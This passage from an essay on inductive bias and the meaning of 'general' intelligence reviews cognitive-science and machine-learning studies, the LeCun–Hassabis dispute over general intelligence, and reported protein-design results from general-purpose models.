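The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that a learner couldn't do without prior knowledge. In *The psychological foundations of culture* (1992), they describe the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve problems our ancestors kept meeting, such as choosing a mate or learning a language.

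One of their reasons is combinatorial explosion. An animal with 20 possible actions at each moment has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions, far too many to try. Another is the frame problem, which here means working out what is relevant. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* explains that a blank slate couldn't tell which of infinitely many problems it had to solve to survive. Tooby and Cosmides add that different problems need different solutions. A taste for ripe fruit helps an animal find food but not choose a mate.

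*Evolution of Domain-Generality* replies that domain-general mechanisms did evolve, although they need some constraints. Innate goals could be one such constraint. Hunger and pain direct an animal to the problems that matter without showing it how to solve them. Dubey and colleagues' agent similarly finished the small game with a reward and curiosity but no knowledge of ladders or princesses. With so little prior knowledge, however, it learned slowly, and a real animal that needed 4 million attempts to find food would not survive.

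General assumptions, such as that similar things behave alike or that simple patterns continue, also rule out many possibilities in every domain. Tooby and Cosmides are right that a learner with no bias would fail, as the no-free-lunch theorems also imply, but this doesn't show that a learner's biases must be specific to food, mates or language. People also learn chess and computer programming, which evolution can't have prepared them for directly. Tooby and Cosmides could answer that people do this by combining older specialised mechanisms, and the argument from combinatorial explosion can't settle which explanation is correct.

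### Gopnik on learning by exploring

The psychologist Alison Gopnik puts more emphasis on how children collect their own evidence. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), on which Gopnik is senior author, argues that strong innate knowledge would undermine the main advantage of learning about causes. Children can figure out how a television remote works, although nothing like it existed when human brains evolved.

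Yiu and colleagues suggest that children seek empowerment, which is high when an agent can produce many different outcomes and control which one occurs. For actions $A$ and outcomes $O$, the quantity to maximise is

$$I(A;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid A)$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and $H(O\mid A)$ is what remains once we know the action. An ordinary light switch offers 1 bit. A dimmer with eight equally used settings offers 3 bits, and a dial that sets the brightness at random offers none. Seeking empowerment therefore avoids a problem with seeking novelty, which can leave a learner staring at television static.

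Babies seem to enjoy control. When researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a three-month-old's foot, the baby kicked to make the mobile move. In a later study, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which gave them less movement to watch but more information about what they controlled. In other experiments, babies smiled when their own actions moved a mobile but not when it moved on its own.

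The evidence from older children is weaker. Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that made stars. One always made the same size, one made random sizes, and one made a size that matched the slot the person used. When asked to make an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose correctly, compared with the researchers' chance level of 33%. But the children showed no clear preference when choosing a machine to play with, although the theory should apply best to play.

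*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, including Gopnik, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in a game like Minecraft. The variety of situations players visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while their empowerment kept rising. Children's progress was more closely related to variety and empowerment than to how new their observations were. This fits Gopnik's account, but progress in the game also gives players more control, so the correlation doesn't show that the children were seeking control.

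Gopnik thinks current AI lacks this kind of exploration. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she called large models "terrible" at thinking of something new. That is hard to accept as a general claim given the recent ARC-AGI-3 results, in which the best models work out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. But Gopnik's own test is whether a system can explore the real world by itself and change its beliefs as a result, and success in small artificial games doesn't meet it.

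In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), Gopnik compares childhood to the early stage of simulated annealing, a search method that starts with wild ideas and then makes smaller and smaller changes. She describes her two-year-old son banging an avocado with a spoon and turning it over instead of eating it. Adults have stronger priors from experience, so they need more evidence to change their minds. Gopnik says children do better on problems with unusual answers. The adults who went straight to the princess show how strong priors can limit exploration.

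But weak priors can't be the whole explanation, because a child who considered every possible causal law equally likely would learn nothing from evidence. Children must favour some explanations from the start or learn to do so early, and an example from Yiu and colleagues suggests how. When two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they copied the action to turn on the light. When the car moved by itself, they still looked towards the light after the car hit the block, but didn't try to turn it on. Children usually begin to infer that they could do so at about four. Before then, they seem to look for causes mainly in what people do.

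## Should a general learner be trained on human-like tasks?

People learn quickly partly because their priors suit the world they live in. Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a general AI needs similar priors and should get them by training on human-like tasks. Hansen was responding to CommAI, a proposal by researchers at Facebook to begin with simple artificial tasks instead.

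### CommAI's kindergarten

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, set out the idea behind CommAI (communication-based AI). The learner explores a world made only of text, like an old adventure game. A program called the Teacher sets tasks, answers a fixed list of questions, and gives a reward when the learner's reply exactly matches one of a few stored answers. Mikolov and colleagues compare this to a kindergarten. Once the learner has picked up basic language and a good way of learning, it moves on to human teachers and the Internet.

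*CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) turned the plan into a set of tests. At each step the learner receives one bit and sends one bit. In an easy task, the learner is given a pattern, such as "C or D", and must say whether the string CCCC fits it. Harder tasks add "and" and "not", or require the learner to write a fitting string. The learner has to discover that groups of bits are letters, that messages have parts, and what words like "or" mean. There is no separate test phase. The tasks keep changing and rewards become rarer, so a good learner is one that needs few examples for each new task.

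The one-bit channel keeps human knowledge out of the design. Unlike a grid of pixels, a stream of bits doesn't show a learner which points are neighbours. Text tasks also need little computing, have known solutions and can build on one another, since a learner that can check a string against a pattern should find it easier to write a string that matches. Baroni and colleagues rejected games such as Go and StarCraft as tests because they reward strategies that work in only one game and can take a lot of computing and specialist knowledge to set up.

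AI researchers had learned to distrust "blocks worlds", artificial settings that may differ greatly from real ones. Mikolov and colleagues reply that their kindergarten is meant to teach a machine how to learn, and that knowledge can come later. Children learn arithmetic from artificial problems at school, then use it in real life and build on it.

### Hansen's argument

Hansen's argument has four steps:

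1. No inductive bias is best in every possible world, so a learner that does well in one world must do badly in some others.
2. An AI only has to work in our world. Its failures in worlds that don't exist do no harm.
3. People want general AI for tasks they find useful, which are a small part of what could happen in our world. A sharper bias would suit this smaller range better.
4. A learner's bias should therefore come from training tasks that share the statistics of human ones.

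By this standard, CommAI is too broad. Hansen imagines a CommAI agent that drives a simulated car by following a teacher's written directions. The directions are usually normal, but some teachers assume a non-Euclidean geometry and write things like "drive until these parallel streets intersect". The best strategy in training is to spend time working out which geometry the teacher has in mind, but doing so on real roads wastes time.

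Some invented numbers show how long the habit could last. Suppose checking the teacher's geometry takes a minute, and getting it wrong wastes an hour. Checking is worthwhile if more than one teacher in 60 is odd. If 100 of the agent's 1,000 training teachers were odd, it should check every time. If it then moves to a real city where all the teachers are normal, but estimates the share of odd ones from all the teachers it has met, it will keep checking for about 5,000 trips.

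A supporter of CommAI could answer that a meta-learner would learn how much teachers vary and adjust its checking to match. Hansen replies that this only moves the problem up a level, because teachers may vary in different ways in training than in the real world. For example, a teacher's beliefs about geometry might depend on the day of the week in training. The best learner would then keep separate statistics for each day, and in the real world it would find patterns that were only coincidences. This is an informal version of the earlier result that the no-free-lunch argument also applies to sequences of tasks.

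The example shows that the wrong training tasks can do harm, but not that useful tasks must resemble human life. School arithmetic has unrealistic statistics and still helps. Hansen's third step is also riskier than the second. Some useful tasks, such as predicting how a protein folds, get their statistics from chemistry rather than everyday human activity. Even the odd geometry is useful, since a navigator has to know that two roads running due north from the equator start out parallel but would meet at the pole.

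Hansen also finds CommAI too narrow, because sending a picture as a stream of bits hides its two-dimensional layout. The learner could work out the layout, but that would take effort away from the general learning CommAI is supposed to test. The image transformers described earlier weaken this complaint a little, since they learned a picture's layout from data. Mikolov and colleagues had suggested that a separate object detector could turn pictures into words. Hansen objects that much of the recent progress in machine learning came from systems that adapt their own representations to the final goal. Hansen accepts that CommAI could be a useful research tool, as long as people remember that its separation of language from vision is a convenience.

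### Working out what a teacher wants

Hansen also argues that a human teacher can express a goal only indirectly, through rewards and instructions that may be imprecise. The generic approach treats the reward as an accurate statement of the goal and everything else as extra information. Hansen's example is a program that learned to play the strategy game *Civilization II* with help from the written manual.

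The alternative is to ask which goal would make the teacher's behaviour sensible. In Bayesian terms,

$$p(\text{goal}\mid\text{behaviour})\propto p(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{goal})\,p(\text{goal})$$

The first factor on the right requires a model of how the teacher acts, which is difficult to learn because the agent mostly sees the teacher teaching. Hansen suggests that an agent enough like the teacher can predict the teacher's actions from what it would do itself with each goal. People want to give the instructions, so the agent's inductive biases should be close to theirs. Hansen expects natural training situations to produce such biases, but leaves open how much realism is worth the extra computation.

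Training a general learner on human-like tasks is an attractive shortcut, but it works only if the training produces human-like biases. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues tested a similar idea.

### Same rules, different guesses

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a game played on a 7-by-7 grid of tiles. One red tile is visible at the start and the rest are covered. Clicking a covered tile shows whether it is red or blue, and the player has to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles on each board follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a symmetrical shape, or a shape and its copy. The researchers chose the rules, four of them from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book that used them as hard cases for simple neural networks.

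For each rule, the team also made boards with similar statistics but without using the rule:

1. They trained a small network to guess the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48, using boards that followed the rule.
2. They started a new board with random colours.
3. They hid each tile in turn and recoloured it at random, using the network's probability that it was red.
4. They went through the whole board 20 times.

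The matched boards had about as many red tiles as the originals, and neighbouring tiles had the same colour about as often, with exceptions for the pyramid and symmetry rules. The team then meta-trained agents separately on each kind of board and tested them on new boards of the same kind. The human players had no such training and knew only that they would be uncovering patterns.

People did better on the rule-based boards than on the matched ones, while the agents did better overall on the matched ones, as did transformers and two other designs. However, the main agent did better on boards that followed the rule for rectangles and crosses, and people did no better on boards that followed the rule for symmetry. People beat the agents on rule-based boards for seven of the eight rules. The agents beat people on matched boards for seven of the eight, although their lead across all eight together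 was not statistically significant.

The difference is clearer in single moves. On one partly uncovered symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people clicked one that had to be red. If this agent used itself as a model of a human teacher, as Hansen suggests, it would predict the wrong move.

Some of the gap may come from the method. A neural network generated the matched boards, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them easier for other networks to learn. People also already knew what a rectangle is. But when the team trained an agent on all eight rules together, it still did better on matched boards, which it had never seen, than on new boards that followed the rules. These results count against the idea that a learner simply absorbs the biases of the people who choose its tasks. Its architecture and training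 method also affect which regularities it learns, and eight rules on a small grid weren't enough to change that.

### Teaching a network to combine words

Tasks can have a much stronger effect when researchers design them to teach a particular skill. Someone who learns the verb "skip" immediately understands "skip backwards" or "skip around a cone twice". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability to combine known parts systematically. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to produce this ability by meta-training a network.

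The researchers first tested 25 people on an invented language whose words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. Each person studied 14 instructions with their answers, then answered ten new ones. They also trained an ordinary transformer on many small languages of this kind, each with its own randomly generated grammar. The transformer received the study examples and a new instruction together, and its weights stayed fixed during the test.

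| | People | Transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on one function word that kept the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in overall accuracy is less surprising given that Lake and Baroni had put typical human mistakes into the training answers, at roughly the rate people made them. When they took the transformer's most probable answer instead of a random sample, the best version got everything right. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. The published likelihoods imply that the version trained with mistakes gave each human answer about 1.7 times as much probability on average as this one did.

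In a more informative comparison, Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of transformer on tasks in which the new instruction always matched one of the study examples, so copying was enough. This version predicted people's answers far worse than the main one. The architecture was the same, so the ability to combine words came from tasks that required it. Lake and Baroni say they used no hand-designed inductive biases, which is true of the network, but they wrote the grammar generator and chose the mistakes.

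The method also brought error rates below 1% on some standard tests that use new words in familiar sentence structures. For these tests, the researchers kept changing the meanings of words during training, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another meta-trained network that combined rules on unseen tasks. Like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed up.

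### Putting a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to control the bias more exactly by first writing it down as the prior of a Bayesian model. The model builds artificial languages from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, and languages that need fewer operations are more probable. They drew 25,000 languages from this prior and used MAML to find starting weights from which an LSTM could learn any of them quickly.

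They tested the network on 56 languages that earlier researchers had used for a Bayesian learner. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well, while the meta-trained LSTM nearly matched the Bayesian learner. The meta-trained LSTM was also much faster, taking at most five minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

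McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Meta-training reduced it only from 19.75 to 19.66. The benefit was larger with less data. For example, perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2 in a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023, preprint). *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a published comment, disputes that the simulations show rapid learning of English. That criticism seems fair for the full text, where the improvement is less than half a percent.

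To check that the network had acquired the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths removed repetition from the prior and meta-trained again. As they expected, the new network was worse at artificial languages that involve repetition. The effects in English were less predictable. They had thought that an operation for synchronizing two parts of a string made the network assign a higher probability to a sentence it had just seen, but removing that operation made no difference.

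### A prior or a counter?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that the network learned a preference for simplicity. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 artificial languages, drawing simple ones more often in some runs and complicated ones more often in others. The networks learned new languages about equally well in both cases, though a learner that had absorbed the prior should have done worse in the second.

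Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained on a single language. One of the languages they tried contains the strings abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, so a learner has to count the letters. Training on one well-chosen language like this could help as much as training on all 5,000, while single languages that don't require such a mechanism gave little benefit. Meta-training also didn't help GRUs, a similar kind of network that can't count this way. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, that it can reuse later. The evidence is indirect because they didn't look inside the networks for the counter. But their conclusion also fits McCoy and Griffiths's removal test, since a network trained without repetition gets no training that would favour a mechanism for it.

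*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that MAML only supplies a starting point for learning, whereas a prior should keep influencing it. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through small training sets. A Bayesian learner doesn't get worse by computing for longer, but when Well and colleagues continued training the network, it overfitted its examples, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

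Well and colleagues also tested how far the network could count, using the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, where $n$ is the number of a's. For every $n$ up to 1,000, they checked whether the network ended the string in the right place. The usual score covers only the 25 most probable strings.

| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | Usual score (best is 1) | Largest $n$ ended correctly |
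|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The Bayesian learner found the exact rule, so it would be right for every $n$. The network learned something like counting, since it extended what it learned from examples with at most four a's to strings with 51. But it didn't learn the exact rule, and more examples didn't help much.

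This failure matters for Hansen's argument. In this language, each extra pair of letters has a probability of 2/3, so a string with more than 38 a's has a probability of $(2/3)^{38}$, or about one in five million. A learner can get such strings wrong and still match the statistics of its tasks, but the errors matter to someone who wants it to use the rule elsewhere. Sharing the statistics of human tasks may therefore be less important than including tasks that force a learner to acquire the right mechanisms, and those tasks can be as artificial as a language made of strings like aabbcc. But most of the benefit appeared on other artificial languages and little of it on English, so an artificial task still has to require the same mechanisms as the real one.

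### The case for broader training

Human-like training could also limit what a learner can do. Kumar and colleagues' agents beat people on most of the boards that had no simple rule, and a scientist might want help with that kind of pattern. Training an AI to share our biases could remove this advantage. Lake and Baroni trained their transformer to make human mistakes because they wanted a model of people, but an engineer who wants correct answers has no reason to reproduce those mistakes.

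Broad training may already contain the structure that human tasks require. For example, Cowsik and colleagues' self-generated programs improved predictions of text, photographs and music without imitating any of them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more ambitious version of this idea, based on the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. Large networks favour simple functions that explain their data, so they should converge on similar representations of reality as they grow. If that is right, sufficiently broad training in simulated worlds should approach the process that generates the real world, and an agent trained in those simulations should work in the real world without further learning.

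This claim is much stronger than the evidence supports. Cowsik and colleagues' learners still predicted English poorly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* itself argues that learned simulators will always be approximate, so agents must cope with differences between training and the real world.

### A world too big to simulate

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed draw a more radical conclusion, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast about their new company, Oak Lab. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its approximations from its own experience. They call this the big world hypothesis. For example, a robot with only enough memory for a map of one city can still cross a continent if it replaces the map as it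 goes, but not if its designers fix the map in advance.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that a larger memory wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent is part of its environment and so faces limits whatever its capacity. On this view, Hansen's human-like tasks have the same weakness as CommAI's bits if training on them ever stops. CommAI is closer to Sutton and Javed's position in one respect, since its learner never stops training.

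The verdict on synthetic data is too sweeping. TabPFN-3 trains only on artificial tables and predicts real ones better than its rivals do, though a table is smaller and better defined than the world a robot moves through. The agents that play ARC-AGI-3 also learn while they play, without changing their weights. Sutton and Javed want learning that lasts, which requires overcoming catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but has not yet done so.

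Continual learning would eventually correct the driving agent's mistake about geometry, but how soon depends on how much weight the agent gives to old experience. If it counts only its last 100 teachers, it will stop checking within 100 normal trips instead of 5,000. But it will also forget about a road that floods once every thousand trips. How quickly to forget is an assumption about how fast the world changes, so an agent that learns all its life still starts with an inductive bias.

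## Can any intelligence be general if every learner is biased?

Whether a biased learner can be general depends on what "general" means. People use the word for at least three different things:

- doing as well as possible in every possible environment
- being able to learn any task that a computer could carry out, given enough time, memory and data
- being competent at the tasks people care about

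The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all possible problems, so they may rule out one kind of generality but not another. Much of the public argument comes from people using "general" to mean different things.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known formal measure of generality comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. The agent's universal intelligence is

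$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every such environment that a computer could simulate, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Like Solomonoff, Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit in an environment's shortest description, to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. IQ tests also reward this preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

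A specialist scores very badly on this measure. Suppose a program for chess, including an opponent, is 1,000 bits long. Perfect play then adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic learner that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation, because the learner adds to its score in many simple environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would score very high, since much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human senses.

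But even AIXI isn't optimal in every environment. Suppose the first move determines the total reward in two environments. In one, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ in the first and $1-p$ in the second, so no agent can expect 1 in both, however much computation it has. AIXI only achieves the best weighted average of expected reward across environments, and the weights are an inductive bias.

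*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that this bias is extreme, because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, while almost all environments are more complex. Leike and Hutter showed that the weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. Legg and Hutter accept that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher.

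### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 this question became a public dispute between two leading AI researchers. On a podcast, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that the term refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us. People are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him making the same point in an earlier talk in Paris.

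Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any practical system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, meaning they come close to an idealised computer that can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented it at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

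### Can one machine learn anything computable?

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't refute Hassabis's claim, because it compares learners on unseen inputs after a fixed amount of data, whereas Hassabis allows the data to grow. A learner that gives every program some weight, as Solomonoff's mixture does, can recover from a poor starting bias, though the bias affects how long learning takes.

Being able to run any program does not make a system a general learner. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it learns nothing without a learning program, and if that program is linear regression, it will never learn a curve. Hassabis's argument therefore also needs the premise that the brain's learning procedure doesn't exclude any computable task, which nobody has shown.

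Also, no single program can learn to predict every computable sequence. As in the proof that nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture, a second program can always print the opposite of what the first predicts. A learner with more computing time could learn that sequence, but it would fail on another. For each computable sequence, some learner with enough resources can predict it. Hassabis was talking about an architecture, which engineers can keep enlarging, so his claim is defensible.

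It is less defensible for agents that act. In the two-environment example, an agent that makes the wrong first move can't recover, and further data only confirm the mistake.

### The case for specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors argued this more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they are confusing two kinds of intelligence, because they think people have neither. Even if brains are approximate Turing machines, they say, finite memory, time and attention limit people to "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

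A rough calculation supports this. Zador estimates that listing the brain's connections takes about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits, so there are at most $2^{3.7\times10^{15}}$ such lists. Sixty yes-or-no inputs have about $10^{18}$ combinations, so there are about $2^{10^{18}}$ functions that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination. Brains can represent almost none of these functions, and ten times as many connections would make little difference.

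But almost all of these functions are patternless, so a learner could only memorise their outputs. The same calculation applies to every physical computer. It shows that brains are finite, which Hassabis had already accepted, but it doesn't show that they are bad at many problems with learnable structure.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. This is good evidence that human chess is far from optimal, but people can plainly still learn the game. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes chess, calculus and aircraft design, it is so broad that calling it "specialised" is misleading.

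They then apply the no-free-lunch theorem to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and measurable. Definitions that cover every computable task aren't feasible, because no algorithm works best for every problem. Definitions that cover only human tasks, or only valuable ones, aren't consistent, because they call a limited range "general".

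The argument about feasibility has a gap, because a system can be good at a task without being the best at it. A system could be second-best at every task people care about, which would make it extremely general in practice without contradicting the theorem. The argument about consistency is mainly about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that semantics matter when a definition sets a field's goal, since researchers who mistake human abilities for full generality may aim only to imitate people. That concern is reasonable, but a field can avoid the problem by stating which tasks it wants a system to learn.

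### Does finite energy favour specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues give a second argument, which doesn't depend on the theorem. A system has finite energy for learning. If it divides energy $B$ equally among $n$ tasks, each task gets $B/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. A system that concentrates on fewer tasks should therefore do better at them.

This assumes that a general system has to prepare for every task in advance. Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't, because it can learn about an environment after arriving there. Their environments also have unequal weights with a finite sum, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all the weight, and an agent could ignore the rest with little effect on its score. Universal intelligence is impractical for other reasons, since nobody can compute the weights exactly and AIXI needs unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter deliberately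 leave resources out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

The energy argument also assumes that learning one task doesn't make another cheaper. Baxter's network, described earlier, shows how much this matters. It has 10,000 weights that all tasks share and 11 more for each task, and the number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the number of weights. If we ignore the constant factor, a budget of a million examples is enough for 99 separate networks, which need 10,011 examples each. With shared weights, the same budget covers 90,000 tasks:

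$$10{,}000+11\times90{,}000=1{,}000{,}000$$

Each new task still requires 11 examples, so no finite number of examples is enough for infinitely many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to that extent. But people care about a finite number of tasks, and how many examples those require depends on how much structure the tasks share.

Goldfeder and colleagues point out that sharing can also cause negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another. Suppose two tasks share a single weight, which should be 1 for one task and −1 for the other. With squared error, the best compromise is 0, which gives an error of 1 on both tasks. Separate weights would give no error on either. Some large models reduce this problem by routing different queries to different subsets of their parameters.

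Goldfeder and colleagues count such routing as specialisation. They predict that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it develops specialised parts internally. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because they could attribute any general system's success to specialised parts. It also removes most of the practical disagreement, because a single system that contains many specialists and can select the right one for each task is general in the sense that most people care about.

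A specialist's advantage also depends on having enough data. A single table often has too little data to determine a good inductive bias, which may be why TabPFN-3, with its broader training, beats models that engineers tuned to individual tables. This shows that the narrowest training isn't always the best, but not that a system should learn everything, since TabPFN-3 still specializes in tables.

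Goldfeder and colleagues say their view is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. They usefully distinguish what the designers know from what the system trains on. Whether the benefit is large enough to keep specialized systems ahead of general ones is an empirical question.

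### A general-purpose model designs proteins

Proteins are a good test because Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. For one target, a model proposed how two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

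The main laboratory test combined general and specialised models:

1. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to them.
2. Specialised models supplied amino-acid sequences for these shapes and selected candidates for testing.
3. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory.

Of these designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one successful design, but 18 of the 35 were for the same target. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this rate with the 19% that the specialised model RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives further comparisons from computer-based tests.

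| Test | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small binding proteins, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised models) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designs built around a required piece of structure | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designs with a required overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting small molecules to proteins | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

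The two laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. On designs built around a required structure, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only OpenAI's internal model beat RFdiffusion. OpenAI warns that memorised data may have affected some of the benchmarks. In another laboratory test, the models redesigned the loops that existing antibody fragments use to attach to a target, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound to it.

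These results are evidence that a general system can match specialists in a technical field. A language model that also writes essays and software now beats specialised models in some tests of protein design. But it is still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is what AlphaFold was built to do. The use of specialised models in the binding experiment fits Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal to combine strong specialists into larger systems.

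The results don't test the energy argument directly, because a direct test would compare a general model and a specialist with equal training budgets. Training GPT-6 almost certainly took far more computation than training RFdiffusion. But equal budgets may not be the most realistic comparison. Millions of people can use one general model for different purposes, so its developer can afford to spend much more on training than a laboratory that works only on proteins.

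### Would the theorem rule out human intelligence too?

The usual reply to no-free-lunch arguments against AGI is that they would rule out human intelligence too. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, points out that the theorems haven't stopped people from using the universe's structure for research and development. Like Hansen, it adds that an AI only has to work in our universe. If people can do science despite the theorems, the theorems give no reason to think that a machine can't.

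LeCun's side can accept all this, because they deny that human intelligence is general. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people are specialised and still very useful, and that an AI doesn't need generality to be powerful either. The reply doesn't refute their claim about people, but it does show that the claim doesn't limit what AI can do. A "specialised" species invented chess and aircraft, so a "specialised" machine might do that and more.

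Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal more ambitious than AGI under many definitions. They call it superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. They leave it to other work to determine which tasks count as useful.

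*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* takes a position between the two sides. It calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting as they stand, because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments, only in most. But it raises the possibility that generalising is very hard for some other reason. For example, institutions and teams of people with computers are more general than individuals but have blind spots of their own, which might result from a common difficulty. This possibility is more serious than the no-free-lunch objection, but it is a conjecture, and only experiments on transfer can show how hard generalising is in practice.

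### General for which tasks?

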